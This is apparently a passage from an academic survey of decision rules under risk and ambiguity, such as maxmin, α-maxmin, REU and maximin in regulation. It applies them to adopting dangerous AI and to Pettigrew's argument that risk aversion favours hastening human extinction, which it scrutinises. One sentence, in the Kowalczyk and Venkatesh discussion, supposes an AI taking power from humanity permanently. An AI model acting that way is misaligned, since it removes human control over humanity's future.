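| Averaging | 0.958 | 0.951 | 0.903 |
| Maxmin | 0.920 | 0.951 | 0.856 |
| α-maxmin with α = 0.75 | 0.939 | 0.951 | 0.880 |
| Smooth rule with a = 20 | 0.945 | 0.951 | 0.884 |

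All three ambiguity-averse planners refuse AI when the alternative is safe but accept it when the alternative has unknown dangers of its own. They prefer the option with the better worst admissible case, which may not be the status quo. For the same reason, doubts about whether AI rulers would be merciful reversed the choice between a stable order and a war.

The reversal depends heavily on the assumption that AI removes the other dangers. If they continued unchanged after its adoption, AI's worst case would be 0.92 × 0.9, or 0.828, and the maxmin planner would refuse it again. AI would have to remove at least 30% of the other danger for her to accept it. The Forecasting Research Institute's results give little reason to expect this. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, of which AI accounts for about 10 points. If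 progress is slow, AI accounts for 2 points, or roughly 30% of the total, so the total is about 7%. Other causes therefore contribute about 5 points in both cases. This is rough arithmetic with medians, and most such catastrophes would leave survivors. Still, anyone who defends a dangerous AI as protection against other dangers should explain which ones it would reduce, and by how much.

A planner might also decline to rank the options until she has enough conviction. Bardier and colleagues propose that she should prefer one option to another only if its worst case and its best case are both at least as good as the other's. When the alternative is safe, this rule leaves her undecided, because AI has the better best case and the worse worst case. When AI removes other dangers, the rule favours AI. A stricter rule, which they credit to Truman Bewley, requires one option to do at least as well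 on every admissible probability. That rule leaves her undecided in both cases, because AI might carry an 8% risk while the other dangers pose none. Since she still has to act, she may need a rule that ranks every pair of options. Bardier and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, extending their own rule to do this leads back to α-maxmin.

### Maximin in regulation

Lawyers and philosophers have argued about maximin, a related rule for regulators who have no probabilities at all. Under maximin, they choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Sunstein starts from three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set for using the rule: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, she cares little for anything she could gain above what the cautious option guarantees, and the options she rejects have outcomes she could hardly accept.

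Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a precautionary principle for environmental policy. In his example, a person who picks the first option either gets $100 or is shot, and a person who picks the second gets either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who had no idea of the odds would give up the chance of the extra $50. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, so a regulator doesn't have to guard against every imaginable disaster.

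The example is persuasive because the extra $50 matters so little. Sunstein accepts that real precautions rarely mean giving up so little, and that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He imagines a society that faces many hazards that might be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities, and an equal number that would be extremely bad and may be up to 90% likely. If the society followed maximin, it could spend everything on the first group and have nothing left for the second.

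Economists have also objected that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk, since it gives up any gain to avoid any chance of the worst outcome. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the chooser has probabilities. He concedes that it may succeed when she has narrow bounds, such as a chance of disaster between 0.02% and 0.05%. His reply therefore protects maximin only when she knows almost nothing about the probabilities. Even then, if humanity might die out with or without AI, maximin cannot rank the two options because their worst outcomes are the same.

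Sunstein thinks regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is and how much they would lose by avoiding it. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million, he sees little reason to ban it, even if the probabilities are unknown. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he gives AI as one example.

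The case for maximin, like the economists' cutoffs, depends on how good the benefits of AI would be. At γ = 2, an AI that brings only faster growth offers the planner a gain of 0.049 and puts 0.951 at risk, which comes fairly close to meeting Rawls's condition that she care little for gains. If AI also halves mortality, going without it is worth only 0.71 on the same scale, and the condition clearly fails. It fails even more clearly for Bostrom's patient, who will die soon without the operation.

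Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, calls maximin a blunt tool where precaution is expensive. He finds the smooth rule hard to apply because it requires a numerical weight for each model, and the true model may not be on the list. He thinks α-maxmin has several advantages for government agencies. Officials must state which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider and how pessimistic to be in balancing them, and politicians and the public can see these judgements, which might otherwise be hidden in technical analysis. This transparency is an advantage, but it leaves open how anyone should choose α. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) argues that the attitude to ambiguity should come from the citizens, because a planner has no good reason to impose more caution on a person who is willing to take an ambiguous option with better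 prospects.

Formal work on social planning also covers ambiguity about how individual risks combine, rather than about the risks themselves. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026), a planner divides a fixed amount of resources among individuals without knowing how their losses depend on one another, so she does not know the distribution of the total loss. Suppose that 100 regions each rely on an AI system with a 1% chance of destroying the region. The expected loss is one region whether the systems fail independently or all together, but the chance of losing every region is practically zero if they fail independently and 1% if they fail together. This difference does not matter to Jones's planner, but a planner who uses maxmin and thinks extinction is worse than the same expected number of deaths would have to assume that the systems share a fault.

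### Which probabilities to admit

If the planner replaces her two models with the estimates from the adversarial collaboration, 0.12% and 20%, she accepts AI under α-maxmin only if α is below about 0.24. If she allows every probability between LeCun's estimate and Yampolskiy's, α has to be below about 0.05. These estimates include outcomes other than extinction, which the calculation treats as equally bad. A planner who accepts AI at α = 0.5 on the original range would refuse it on either wider range, even though her aversion to ambiguity is unchanged.

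If the planner excluded every estimate that nobody can test, she would have no bounds left on the probability of catastrophe. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that predictions of human extinction lack the necessary detail. Applied consistently, that standard would also rule out the reassuring estimates, since an estimate of 0.01% is no easier to test than one of 99.9%.

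To improve the list, Carpenter and colleagues suggest that one team write detailed scenarios of possible AI disasters and that independent insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood of each and the damage it would do. American terrorism insurers already do something similar. In a recent exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, in a scenario that specified the street corner and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues argue that repeating the process would correct the habit of judging future dangers only by past ones, and could also reduce excessive fear by attaching low probabilities to implausible stories.

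The underwriters would still be guessing about events with no history of claims. Under maxmin, adding an admissible model can lower an option's worst case but never raise it. If analysts spent years imagining how AI might go wrong and no time on the dangers of going without it, AI would look steadily worse even if none of their scenarios was likely. Analysts need to examine the dangers of both options with equal effort, and the underwriters need to be free to remove models as well as add them.

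### The value of finding out

Waiting to learn more seems sensible when nobody knows the risk, and Sunstein and Farber both discuss delaying a decision for this reason. Farber cites an estimate that early information about climate thresholds, beyond which damage becomes abrupt, could be worth as much as 3% of gross world product. Sunstein warns that delay can also do serious harm, and that an agency without enough information to decide will probably also lack the information to weigh the downsides of waiting.

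Suppose that, in the illustrative case, research could reveal which of the two models is right. The averaging planner would adopt AI if the risk was 0.5% and refuse it if the risk was 8%. This plan is worth 0.973 to her, against 0.9575 for adopting AI now. By the formulas of Jones's model, she would be willing to wait nearly 29 years for the answer, because faster growth benefits her little at γ = 2. At γ = 1.01, where her cutoff is 35%, she would adopt AI whatever the research showed, so she would not wait.

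Moderate ambiguity aversion can make research more valuable. Under the smooth rule with a = 10, the planner would refuse AI today, and learning the true risk would be worth 0.020 to her, compared with 0.016 to the averaging planner. Under pure maxmin, however, the research is worth nothing. In the worst case, she would learn that the risk is 8% and go without AI, as she was going to do anyway. The most cautious planner has no reason to fund safety research if its only benefit is learning how dangerous the AI is. This is a serious weakness in maxmin as a guide to AI policy.

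Maxmin can lead her to refuse free information. Suppose she is confident that the overall risk is 4%, so AI is worth 0.96 and she plans to adopt it. Training has given the AI one of two equally likely internal designs. As far as she knows, each design's risk could be anywhere from 0 to 8%, as long as the two average 4%. Someone offers her a free inspection that reveals which design the AI has. Whichever design it reveals, she would then know only that the risk is between 0 and 8%. AI's worst case would fall to 0.92, below the 0.951 she gets without AI, so she would not adopt it. She foresees this and therefore prefers not to inspect. A planner who uses α-maxmin with α above about 0.61 would also avoid the inspection. An averaging planner who has no reason to think either design more dangerous would still put the risk at 4% afterwards, and would lose nothing by inspecting.

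The planner could decide in advance to adopt the AI whatever the inspection reveals, and keep to that decision. Buchak gave Briggs the same reply about risk aversion, but here too a later government might cancel the plan. After the inspection, the planner could instead discard any probabilities that would make her abandon the plan. But then her view of how dangerous the AI is would depend on what she had already intended to do with it.

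Alternatively, she could avoid the conflict by allowing any risk from 0 to 8% for each design separately, without requiring an average of 4%. The overall risk would then also lie between 0 and 8%, and she would refuse AI both before and after the inspection. But she would have to ignore her knowledge that the overall risk is 4%.

A defender of maxmin might also accept the result. Before the inspection, each design offsets any danger the other adds, and the inspection removes this protection. That explains why a regulator who follows maxmin prefers not to inspect, but she would find it hard to give the public this reason for turning down a free safety inspection.

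The example requires the planner to be sure of the total risk but ignorant of its parts, which is unusual. AI is closer to the reverse, since developers can test particular systems for particular dangers but nobody has a firm figure for the overall risk of catastrophe. Most of the information a society could collect soon would probably narrow the range of admissible risks, and an ambiguity-averse planner has no reason to avoid collecting it.

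## Pettigrew's argument that risk aversion favours human extinction

In Jones's and Bostrom's models nothing is worse than extinction, so caution counts against risking it. Pettigrew adds a worse future, in which humanity survives for a billion years and almost everyone suffers. He argues that a moderately risk-averse person who judges futures by the happiness and misery in them should then prefer to hasten human extinction. He offers this argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as a recommendation. Longtermism is the view that the effects of present choices on the far future are among the most important moral considerations.

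Pettigrew first set out the argument in January 2022. He made an important change to the numbers later that year in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, and *The Monist* published the final version in 2024.

### The longtermist case for survival

Longtermists usually argue from expected value. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and with ten billion people alive at any time, that would allow 10¹⁹ years of human life. Pettigrew compares two donations. One buys malaria nets and has a 90% chance of saving ten children, who would each live another 70 years, so it adds 630 expected years of life. The other lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million billion, which adds about 9,000 expected years.

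Pettigrew accepts the longtermist's way of valuing futures for the sake of argument and changes only the decision rule. A moral theory such as utilitarianism specifies which outcomes are best, but it leaves open how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. He holds that the right choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends once morality has supplied the utilities, and that the correct theory is REU. On the weaker version of his argument, each person applies her own risk function. (On the stronger version, morality requires everyone to choose cautiously.)

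### Four futures and two charities

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can do nothing or give to one of two charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to secure a long and happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. One unit of value is a year of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure. The middling future covers everything from a long, mediocre history to a shorter, happier one. In the table, ε is 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

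| Future | Value | Probability if she does nothing | Change from the Happy Future Fund | Change from the Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | +3ε | −2ε |
| Middling | 10¹³ | about 0.999 | +2ε | −2ε |
| Early extinction | 10⁶ | 10⁻³ | −6ε | +6ε |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | +ε | −2ε |

The Happy Future Fund makes a long miserable future more likely because its attempt to secure a long happy future may succeed only in making the future long. Pettigrew compares this to virus research in which, to prepare for a pathogen, scientists make a more dangerous version that could escape or fall into the wrong hands. He thinks AI safety research carries a similar risk, since people who imagine the worst uses of a technology may show others how to carry them out. He admits that all these probabilities are speculative.

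Under expected utility theory, the Happy Future Fund is best because it adds about two billion units on average, while the Quiet End Foundation subtracts about 2,000. But with the risk function R(x) = x^1.5, the Quiet End Foundation raises the REU of the future by about three billion units and the Happy Future Fund lowers it by about 1.5 billion. Pettigrew reports that the Quiet End Foundation also ranks first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last for every R(x) = xⁿ with n above 3/2. Risk aversion at n = 1.5 is not extreme, since the birdwatcher would still give up 35 certain species for an even chance of slightly more than 100.

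### Why mild caution is enough

The result depends on where in the range of probabilities each change occurs. REU weights the step up to the long happy future by R(p), where p is that future's probability. It weights the step up from long misery to extinction by R(1 − s), where s is the probability of long misery. With R(x) = xⁿ, the slope of R at x is n × x^(n−1). A small change in the chance of the long happy future therefore counts in proportion to

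n × p^(n−1)

while the same change in the chance of long misery counts in proportion to about n, because 1 − s is very close to 1.

At p = 10⁻⁶ and n = 1.5, the factor p^(n−1) is one thousandth. The Happy Future Fund raises the chance of the long happy future three times as much as it raises the chance of long misery, but the donor counts the first change as a gain of only 4.5 million units and the second as a loss of 1.5 billion. The long happy future contributes half the expected utility of doing nothing, but only about 0.1% of the REU of doing nothing.

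The middling future makes almost no difference with these figures, so the Happy Future Fund is better than doing nothing only if

3 × p^(n−1) > 1.

With p = 10⁻⁶, this fails once n passes 1.08, well below Pettigrew's 3/2. A donor with n = 1.08 is barely cautious, since she values an even chance of 100 species as much as 47 species for certain. The threshold is low because the long happy future is so unlikely. The next table keeps Pettigrew's values and the charities' effects but moves probability from the middling future to the happy one.

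| Probability of the long happy future | Exponent above which the Happy Future Fund is worse than doing nothing | Exponent above which it is worse than the Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 2.58 | 1.74 |

A fairly risk-averse donor (n = 1.5) who thinks a long happy future is as likely as not should still support the Happy Future Fund's work for survival. Optimism had a similar effect on the cautious society that planned for a war among AI systems because it would probably flourish anyway. So Pettigrew's result applies to people who are both cautious and very pessimistic about the chance of an excellent future.

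Donating to the Quiet End Foundation, on the other hand, is better than doing nothing at practically any exponent above 1. A donation takes equal amounts of probability from the best and worst futures, whose values cancel out, so on average it does almost no harm. The equal amounts are an odd assumption, because the long happy future is a thousand times as likely as the miserable one, and one would expect a charity that makes extinction more likely to prevent many more happy futures than miserable ones.

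### Whether saving humanity makes misery more likely

If the Happy Future Fund raised the chances of the two good futures without making long misery more likely, it would stochastically dominate doing nothing, and so would be better on every risk function. The argument therefore depends on the premise that work for survival also raises the chance of long misery, and on the size of that increase. In the January version, the Fund raises the chance of long misery by 10% in relative terms, but the chance of the long happy future by only 0.03%. Pettigrew explains why the effort might backfire, but gives no evidence that it would do so on this scale.

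His revised article uses a more principled rule. Each charity changes the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁵, and the probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion to their size. A donor who makes extinction less likely makes every kind of survival more likely by the same percentage. Under this rule, the January figures no longer support extinction at any exponent below about 6,900. The donor would favour the Happy Future Fund instead, because most of the probability the fund takes from extinction now goes to the middling future and hardly any to misery.

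Pettigrew reaches his conclusion again because he also changes the starting figures:

| Future | Value, January 2022 | Value, revised | Probability, January 2022 | Probability, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Middling | 10¹³ | 10¹¹ | about 0.999 | about 0.99 |
| Early extinction | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |

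On the revised figures, the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units of expected utility and the Quiet End Foundation subtracts about as much. Their ranking reverses at an exponent of about 1.41, so Pettigrew's claim about exponents of 1.5 and above still holds.

A very cautious donor gives almost no weight to the long happy future. If the charities change the other probabilities in proportion, she in effect compares the value of the middling future, which is nearly certain if humanity survives, with the expected badness of long misery. In the revised version these are 10¹¹ and 10¹², so long misery outweighs the middling future. With the January figures they were 10¹³ and 10¹⁰, so it did not. Pettigrew made the middling future a hundred times less valuable and long misery a hundred times more likely, and his conclusion depends on both changes.

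The value of the middling future deserves more scrutiny than Pettigrew gives it. He sets it equal to ten years of extraordinary happiness for ten billion people. If that future consists of a billion years of mediocre life for the same number of people, an average year of life in it is worth one hundred-millionth of a very happy year. At that rate, the coming century of human life, which is all that early extinction leaves, is worth only 10,000 very happy years in total. An average that low is possible if most of the happiness and misery cancel out, and Pettigrew does say that many people in the middling future are miserable. But if that future were worth slightly more than a century of extraordinary happiness for everyone, instead of a decade, even a donor with an exponent of 2 would favour the Happy Future Fund.

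Pettigrew tries replacing his 1% chance of extinction with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six and with the 2% that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave in August 2022. Neither changes the ranking for exponents of 1.5 or more. It also doesn't matter whether a donation changes the chance of extinction by one in a hundred or one in ten million, because making a donation more powerful increases its good and bad effects together. The ranking depends more on how likely the long happy future is, and on how much more likely it is than misery. If the happy future had a probability of 0.1 and misery 0.001, keeping the ratio of 100 to 1, the exponent at which the order reverses would rise from 1.41 to about 3.

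His result is less stable when both charities also spend money on improving any surviving future. He assumes they multiply the odds of the middling future against long misery by some factor, and the odds of the long happy future by twice that factor. With an exponent of 1.5, a factor just above 1 puts the Happy Future Fund ahead. With 1.7, the factor has to be nearly 5. With 2, a factor of 9 is too small, though his formulas imply that 10 would be enough. Pettigrew concludes that very cautious donors would need a dramatic shift towards improving the future before they preferred to save it.

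### Whether misery can be as bad as happiness is good

The argument also assumes that the worst long future is exactly as bad as the best is good. On Pettigrew's revised figures, a donor with an exponent of 1.5 would favour the Happy Future Fund if long misery were less than about 41% as bad as he assumes, and a donor with an exponent of 2 would favour it if long misery were less than about 10% as bad. On the January figures, a donor with an exponent of 1.5 would prefer doing nothing to the Happy Future Fund even if long misery were only 1% as bad.

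The assumption may also favour survival too much. Pettigrew mentions that some people think pain can be more intense than any pleasure. If they are right, even expected utility theory might recommend the Quiet End Foundation. On his January figures, it does so once long misery is more than 5/3 times as bad as the long happy future is good. On the revised figures, misery would have to be about 100 times as bad, because the happy future is 100 times as likely. A longtermist therefore needs a view about how bad lives can get, whatever her attitude to risk, but under expected utility theory she can hold a pessimistic view and still favour survival if the happy future is much more likely than misery.

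### What concave utility recommends

Under expected utility theory, the donor can be cautious about total happiness only if she thinks extra happiness matters less as the total grows. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen describes human survival as a gamble that such a person might want to refuse even if survival is better on average. A world without humans would still contain animal suffering, but only for another one or two billion years, until the brightening sun boils the seas. Humans might spread suffering much further and make it last much longer.

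In Pettigrew's case, for example, the function u(v) = 1 − exp(−av/10¹⁹) makes long misery eᵃ times as bad as the long happy future is good. A higher a means more caution. On the January figures, the Happy Future Fund is worse than doing nothing when eᵃ is above 3, which means a is above about 1.1. On the revised figures, eᵃ has to be above about 100, which means a is above about 4.6.

Concave utility can therefore favour extinction too, but the donor has to be more cautious than under REU. Suppose she faces an even chance of the long happy future or early extinction. On the January figures, an REU maximizer at the threshold would swap this gamble for a sure future 47% as good as the long happy one, and a donor with concave utility at her threshold would swap it for one 37% as good. On the revised figures, the percentages are 38% and 15%.

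The two rules also treat optimism differently. Under expected utility theory, the choice depends only on how much each charity changes each probability, so a donor with concave utility gives the same answer on the January changes whether the long happy future has a probability of one in a million or one half. Becoming more hopeful doesn't let her avoid the argument's conclusion unless she also changes her view of the charities' effects.

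A different concave function could support extinction much more readily. If utility had a ceiling not far above the value of the middling future, as Jones's function for consumption has a ceiling not far above current wealth, the long happy future would be hardly better than the middling one, while long misery could still be enormously worse. If utility also had a floor, the effect would be the opposite in a very bad world, because more misery would barely lower an agent's utility near the floor, giving her less reason to fear it. Mogensen points out that an agent with bounded utility may have to avoid or seek risks in moral value, depending on how good the world is as a whole.

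### Better ways to prevent a miserable future

Even a donor who puts avoiding long misery first may not have to support extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that she could work directly against the causes of long misery, such as permanent totalitarianism, war, poverty or factory farming. For the same reduction in the chance of long misery, making good futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They add that this work is probably more feasible than ending humanity and would also help people alive today.

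Their comparison holds the reduction in misery fixed, so a supporter of the Quiet End Foundation could reply that extinction prevents more misery for the same money. On Pettigrew's revised figures, a donor with an exponent of 1.5 prefers direct work as long as it reduces the chance of long misery by at least 59% as much as the Foundation would. With an exponent of 2, the threshold rises to 90%, because she cares less about the good futures that extinction destroys. The objection therefore depends on the relative effectiveness of the two methods, and very cautious donors give direct work little extra credit for keeping humanity alive.

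However, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have a strong argument that trying to cause extinction might not be effective. They doubt that anyone could end humanity peacefully. Most people want children, and even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement doesn't expect to succeed, since he would need everyone to comply. Someone serious about extinction would have to use means such as climate change, nuclear or biological weapons, or a reckless race to advanced AI. Any of these might leave people alive in a worse world, and an AI could take power from humanity permanently without killing everyone.

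On the revised figures, the Quiet End Foundation makes extinction more likely by one in 100,000 but long misery less likely by only about one in a trillion. For a donor with an exponent of 1.5, the whole benefit disappears if the attempt causes long misery once for every 17 million times it causes extinction. Nobody could be confident that a war or an uncontrolled AI would cause long misery so rarely. Pettigrew stipulates that his charity is peaceful and painless, so this risk doesn't refute his calculation, but it gives a risk-averse person a good reason not to act on it.

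They also consider whether humanity should postpone extinction because it might later be able to prevent terrible suffering on other planets. In their example, civilizations on Earth and on another planet will both become utopias with probability 0.7, and otherwise both become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. With R(p) = p², one planet's future has an REU of −2, so the cautious agent would rather have no civilization there. If humanity waits before ending itself, it has an even chance of learning how to reach the other planet and prevent civilization there too.

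The REU of waiting is −15.5, while the REU of immediate extinction on Earth alone is −2. Under REU she should therefore not wait, even though waiting might replace a gamble she dislikes with nothing. Waiting roughly halves the weight on the dystopia, from 0.51 to about 0.28, but cuts the weight on the utopia to about a quarter, from 0.49 to about 0.12. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find this puzzling but leave open whether it is a weighty reason to abandon REU. The result shows that someone who wants extinction to avoid risk may want something very different from someone who wants it to prevent suffering.

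### Pettigrew's survey of ways out

Pettigrew allows that a longtermist could accept the conclusion. Many people would find it absurd to support extinction, but longtermists already ask donors to fund a tiny chance of helping the far future rather than save children from malaria. Since they set common sense aside in that case, they cannot easily dismiss his conclusion for clashing with it.

Most of the replies Pettigrew examines change what counts as good. Counting animals and conscious AI systems doesn't defeat the argument, since a long future could contain vast numbers of suffering minds as well as happy ones. Human welfare has risen over the past few centuries, but the welfare of farm animals has fallen while their numbers have grown. If the extra minds make good long futures better and bad ones worse, without changing the value of early extinction, the Quiet End Foundation's lead grows.

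Art, science and philosophy are more promising, because they might improve the long happy future without making a long miserable one correspondingly worse. On the revised figures, extinction still ranks first with an exponent of 1.5 if such achievements make the long happy future two and a half times as good, and with 1.6 if they make it eight times as good. Larger gains could reverse the ranking. Mogensen gives a reason to doubt that achievements add up in this way. Francis Ford Coppola's career as a film-maker might have been a greater achievement if he had stopped after *Apocalypse Now* in 1979, even though he would have made fewer films. If achievement depends on the average rather than the total, a long future adds to it only if people keep up the standard.

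Another reply is that the existence of intelligent, moral beings is good in itself, which would make even the miserable future less bad. Pettigrew thinks such beings are valuable for what they can do, such as loving one another and creating art, and in the miserable future they never do these things. Mogensen discusses a similar view, that people should preserve humanity because it is valuable, as they would preserve a great painting. He objects that this view applies only to things that are good on the whole, and that if human survival would bring more suffering than happiness, that is strong evidence that humanity is not. In Pettigrew's case, the expected balance of happiness over misery is positive, so Mogensen's objection has less force.

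Pettigrew also considers people's wish for humanity to continue, and what present people owe to earlier generations who worked and sacrificed for the future. He answers that hardly anyone wants humanity to continue however badly people live. That is right about the long miserable future, but extinction would also defeat those wishes in the far more likely futures that people would want. Someone who thinks it good to satisfy such wishes should therefore give the middling future a higher value, and that value determines the choice for very cautious donors.

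A right to go on living or to have children may not defeat Pettigrew's argument, since he thinks such rights give way under most moral theories when the stakes are high enough. But under those theories, a tiny reduction in the chance of misery might not be enough to override these rights, particularly when pursuing it means trying to kill everyone.

Finally, one could reject REU. Pettigrew tests it by offering the birdwatcher two trips on which the risky reserves do well in opposite circumstances. If she chooses the safe reserve both times, she sees 98 species, while the two risky reserves together guarantee 100. He replies that if she knows about both choices in advance, she will foresee that taking the risky reserve first leads her to take the other risky reserve next, and so she sees 100. If she doesn't know, she is no worse off than an expected utility maximizer who loses money by betting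 both before and after receiving new evidence. This answers the objection but doesn't settle the dispute over independence.

In January 2022, Pettigrew found attempts to avoid the pro-extinction conclusion by changing the values assigned to futures somewhat ad hoc, though he hoped the argument went wrong somewhere. In the abstract of the 2024 version, he expects many readers to take the conclusion as proof that the longtermist's moral theory or her way of valuing futures is mistaken, but he remains agnostic himself.

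## Whose attitude to risk a society should use

Pettigrew describes eight hikers climbing a snow-covered mountain, roped together. Their leader reaches a stretch where a fall would drag everyone down and injure them badly, and where turning back halfway is nearly impossible. The weather is changing, so she has to decide without consulting the others. All eight agree on how good the summit would be, how bad an injury would be and how likely each is. But three are cautious enough to want to descend, while the other five would go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should take them down.

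A numerical example shows how much extra weight this gives to the cautious. Suppose the summit is worth 10, a safe descent 7 and an injury 0, and the chance of reaching the summit is 0.8. The five bolder hikers maximize expected utility, so going on is worth 8 to them. The three cautious hikers use R(p) = p², so going on is worth 6.4 to them. Pettigrew suggests that a group could use a weighted average of its members' risk functions. With equal weights, going on is worth 7.4 and the leader should continue. She should descend only if each cautious hiker gets at least 2.8 times the weight of each bolder hiker.

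In the weaker version of Pettigrew's argument for extinction, each donor follows her own attitude to risk. He uses the example of the hikers to suggest that she may not be entitled to do so when other people could get hurt.

### Caution on behalf of others

Under Buchak's Risk Principle (2017), someone choosing for one other person should use that person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Mogensen (2022), in the working paper *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, retells Buchak's supporting example, in which an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm completely but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave mild or moderate pain in either case. If we don't know the acquaintance's attitude to risk, Buchak thinks we should apply ice unless a pulled muscle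 is very unlikely.

Buchak suggests that the most cautious reasonable attitude gives the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half, so R(0.5) = ⅙, or roughly R(p) = p^2.6. The birdwatcher would then swap an even chance of 100 species for 17 certain ones. Since nobody knows the attitudes to risk of people not yet born, she concludes that choices mainly affecting the future should be very cautious, and she applies this to climate policy.

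Pettigrew accepts the core of Buchak's principle but thinks it goes too far. It rules out taking a risk for an acquaintance unless the chooser knows her attitude to risk, even if there is overwhelming evidence that she likes taking risks and only a one-in-a-million chance that she is as cautious as a reasonable person can be. On Pettigrew's version, the chooser weights each attitude the person might have by how likely it is given the evidence, then gives the more cautious ones some extra weight. He treats groups similarly, so a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens think the dangers outweigh the benefits. He also limits the rule to choices that could harm someone. A traveller booking a holiday for two may therefore pick a city that will be either good or wonderful over one that is sure to be very good, even if her companion dislikes risk.

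When a choice affects who will exist, Pettigrew would work out a combined attitude for each possible population and then combine those, again favouring the cautious. Most people today seem to be risk-averse, and he expects this to continue. If so, the principle may require even bold people to act on his calculation in favour of extinction. In a 2019 lecture, Buchak used her own theory to argue that preventing extinction should come first, then improving the health of people now alive, and then improving the chances of a wonderful distant future. Her ranking makes sense if extinction is among the worst outcomes, but Pettigrew's argument includes an outcome far worse than extinction.

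Pettigrew considers the objection that people in a long happy future might evolve to be bolder, once scarcity no longer made caution useful. He replies that these people would be the lucky ones, and that those who suffer in the bad futures should have more say. But the calculation already counts their suffering by assigning the miserable future an enormous negative utility, so giving their attitudes extra weight risks counting it twice.

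Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a more ordinary principle explains the hikers example: one should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This principle also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the surgeon doesn't know her general attitude to risk. Pettigrew's rule seems to forbid the operation, since the patient might be very cautious. The two explanations have very different implications for humanity's future. A duty not to expose people to such risks without their consent would count against launching a dangerous AI, but also against trying to end humanity.

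They also ask why anyone should favour the cautious. A person could complain that a society took too few risks on her behalf, just as she could complain that it took too many. A more even-handed society could average all reasonable attitudes to risk, or rank one option above another only when it is better under every reasonable attitude. Buchak answers that we treat risk differently from taste. If most people like chocolate ice cream, that is a good reason to buy it for a stranger, but we need more than most people's willingness to gamble before we gamble on a stranger's behalf. This is plausible when the gamble risks serious harm, but less so when refusing it also leaves people to die, as in Bostrom's comparison with surgery.

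### Adding up people before or after risk

Even if everyone has the same attitude to risk, applying it to a group is harder than it looks. In an example from Mogensen's working paper, two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, both use R(p) = p². Either they each get a welfare of 5 for certain, or a coin flip decides which of them gets 11 and which gets nothing.

One method adds up welfare within each outcome and then applies the risk function to the totals. By this method the coin flip is better, because it gives a total of 11 however it lands, against 10 for the sure thing. The other method first calculates what each option is worth to each person and then adds up those values. By this method the sure thing is better, because the flip is worth only 2.75 to each person, or 5.5 in all. Both people also prefer the sure thing. The two methods can disagree when R is convex, but under expected utility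 theory they always agree, provided that the population is fixed and everyone shares the same probabilities.

Mogensen (2024), in the published version of *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk requires the second method. If we choose for Afryea's sake but replace her attitude to risk with our own, we treat her somewhat as a paternalist would. This is harder to justify if we admit that her attitude is as reasonable as ours. Pettigrew's calculation uses the first method, because it adds up the happiness and misery in each future before applying R.

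A total utilitarian could answer that the coin flip at least produces more welfare. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, like Mogensen, give a case where it doesn't. The table uses illustrative utilities of 1 for a small benefit and 10 for a large one.

| Probability | First policy, Ann | First policy, Bob | Second policy, Ann | Second policy, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
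| 98% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If Ann and Bob both use R(p) = p², both prefer the first policy. Ann values the first policy at 1 and the second at 0.981, while Bob values them at 0.001 and 0.0004. Yet in every row, the policies produce the same benefits and differ only in who receives which. Someone who cares only about how good the outcomes are must be indifferent between them. Mogensen infers that consequentialists, who hold that only the value of outcomes matters morally, cannot use the second method. This is awkward for Pettigrew, who addresses his argument to utilitarian longtermists.

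According to Mogensen, Pettigrew replied in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that it is our choice of risk function that we must justify to other people. Evidence settles the probabilities and morality settles the utilities, but neither settles how cautious to be, so the people affected deserve a say in that. Mogensen answers that this does not justify choosing the second policy against the wishes of both Ann and Bob. The two policies tie under every risk function, so a person could choose the second without considering Ann's and Bob's attitudes to risk at all. This answer is convincing as long as the reason for consulting people is respect for them.

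The conflict is weaker when a gamble gives everyone the same outcome. Adding up the gamble's value to each person then gives the same result as applying the equally weighted average of their risk functions to the total. The roped hikers are in this position, and people now alive who face extinction from AI roughly are too. Mogensen's objection is stronger against Pettigrew, because the futures he considers contain different people.

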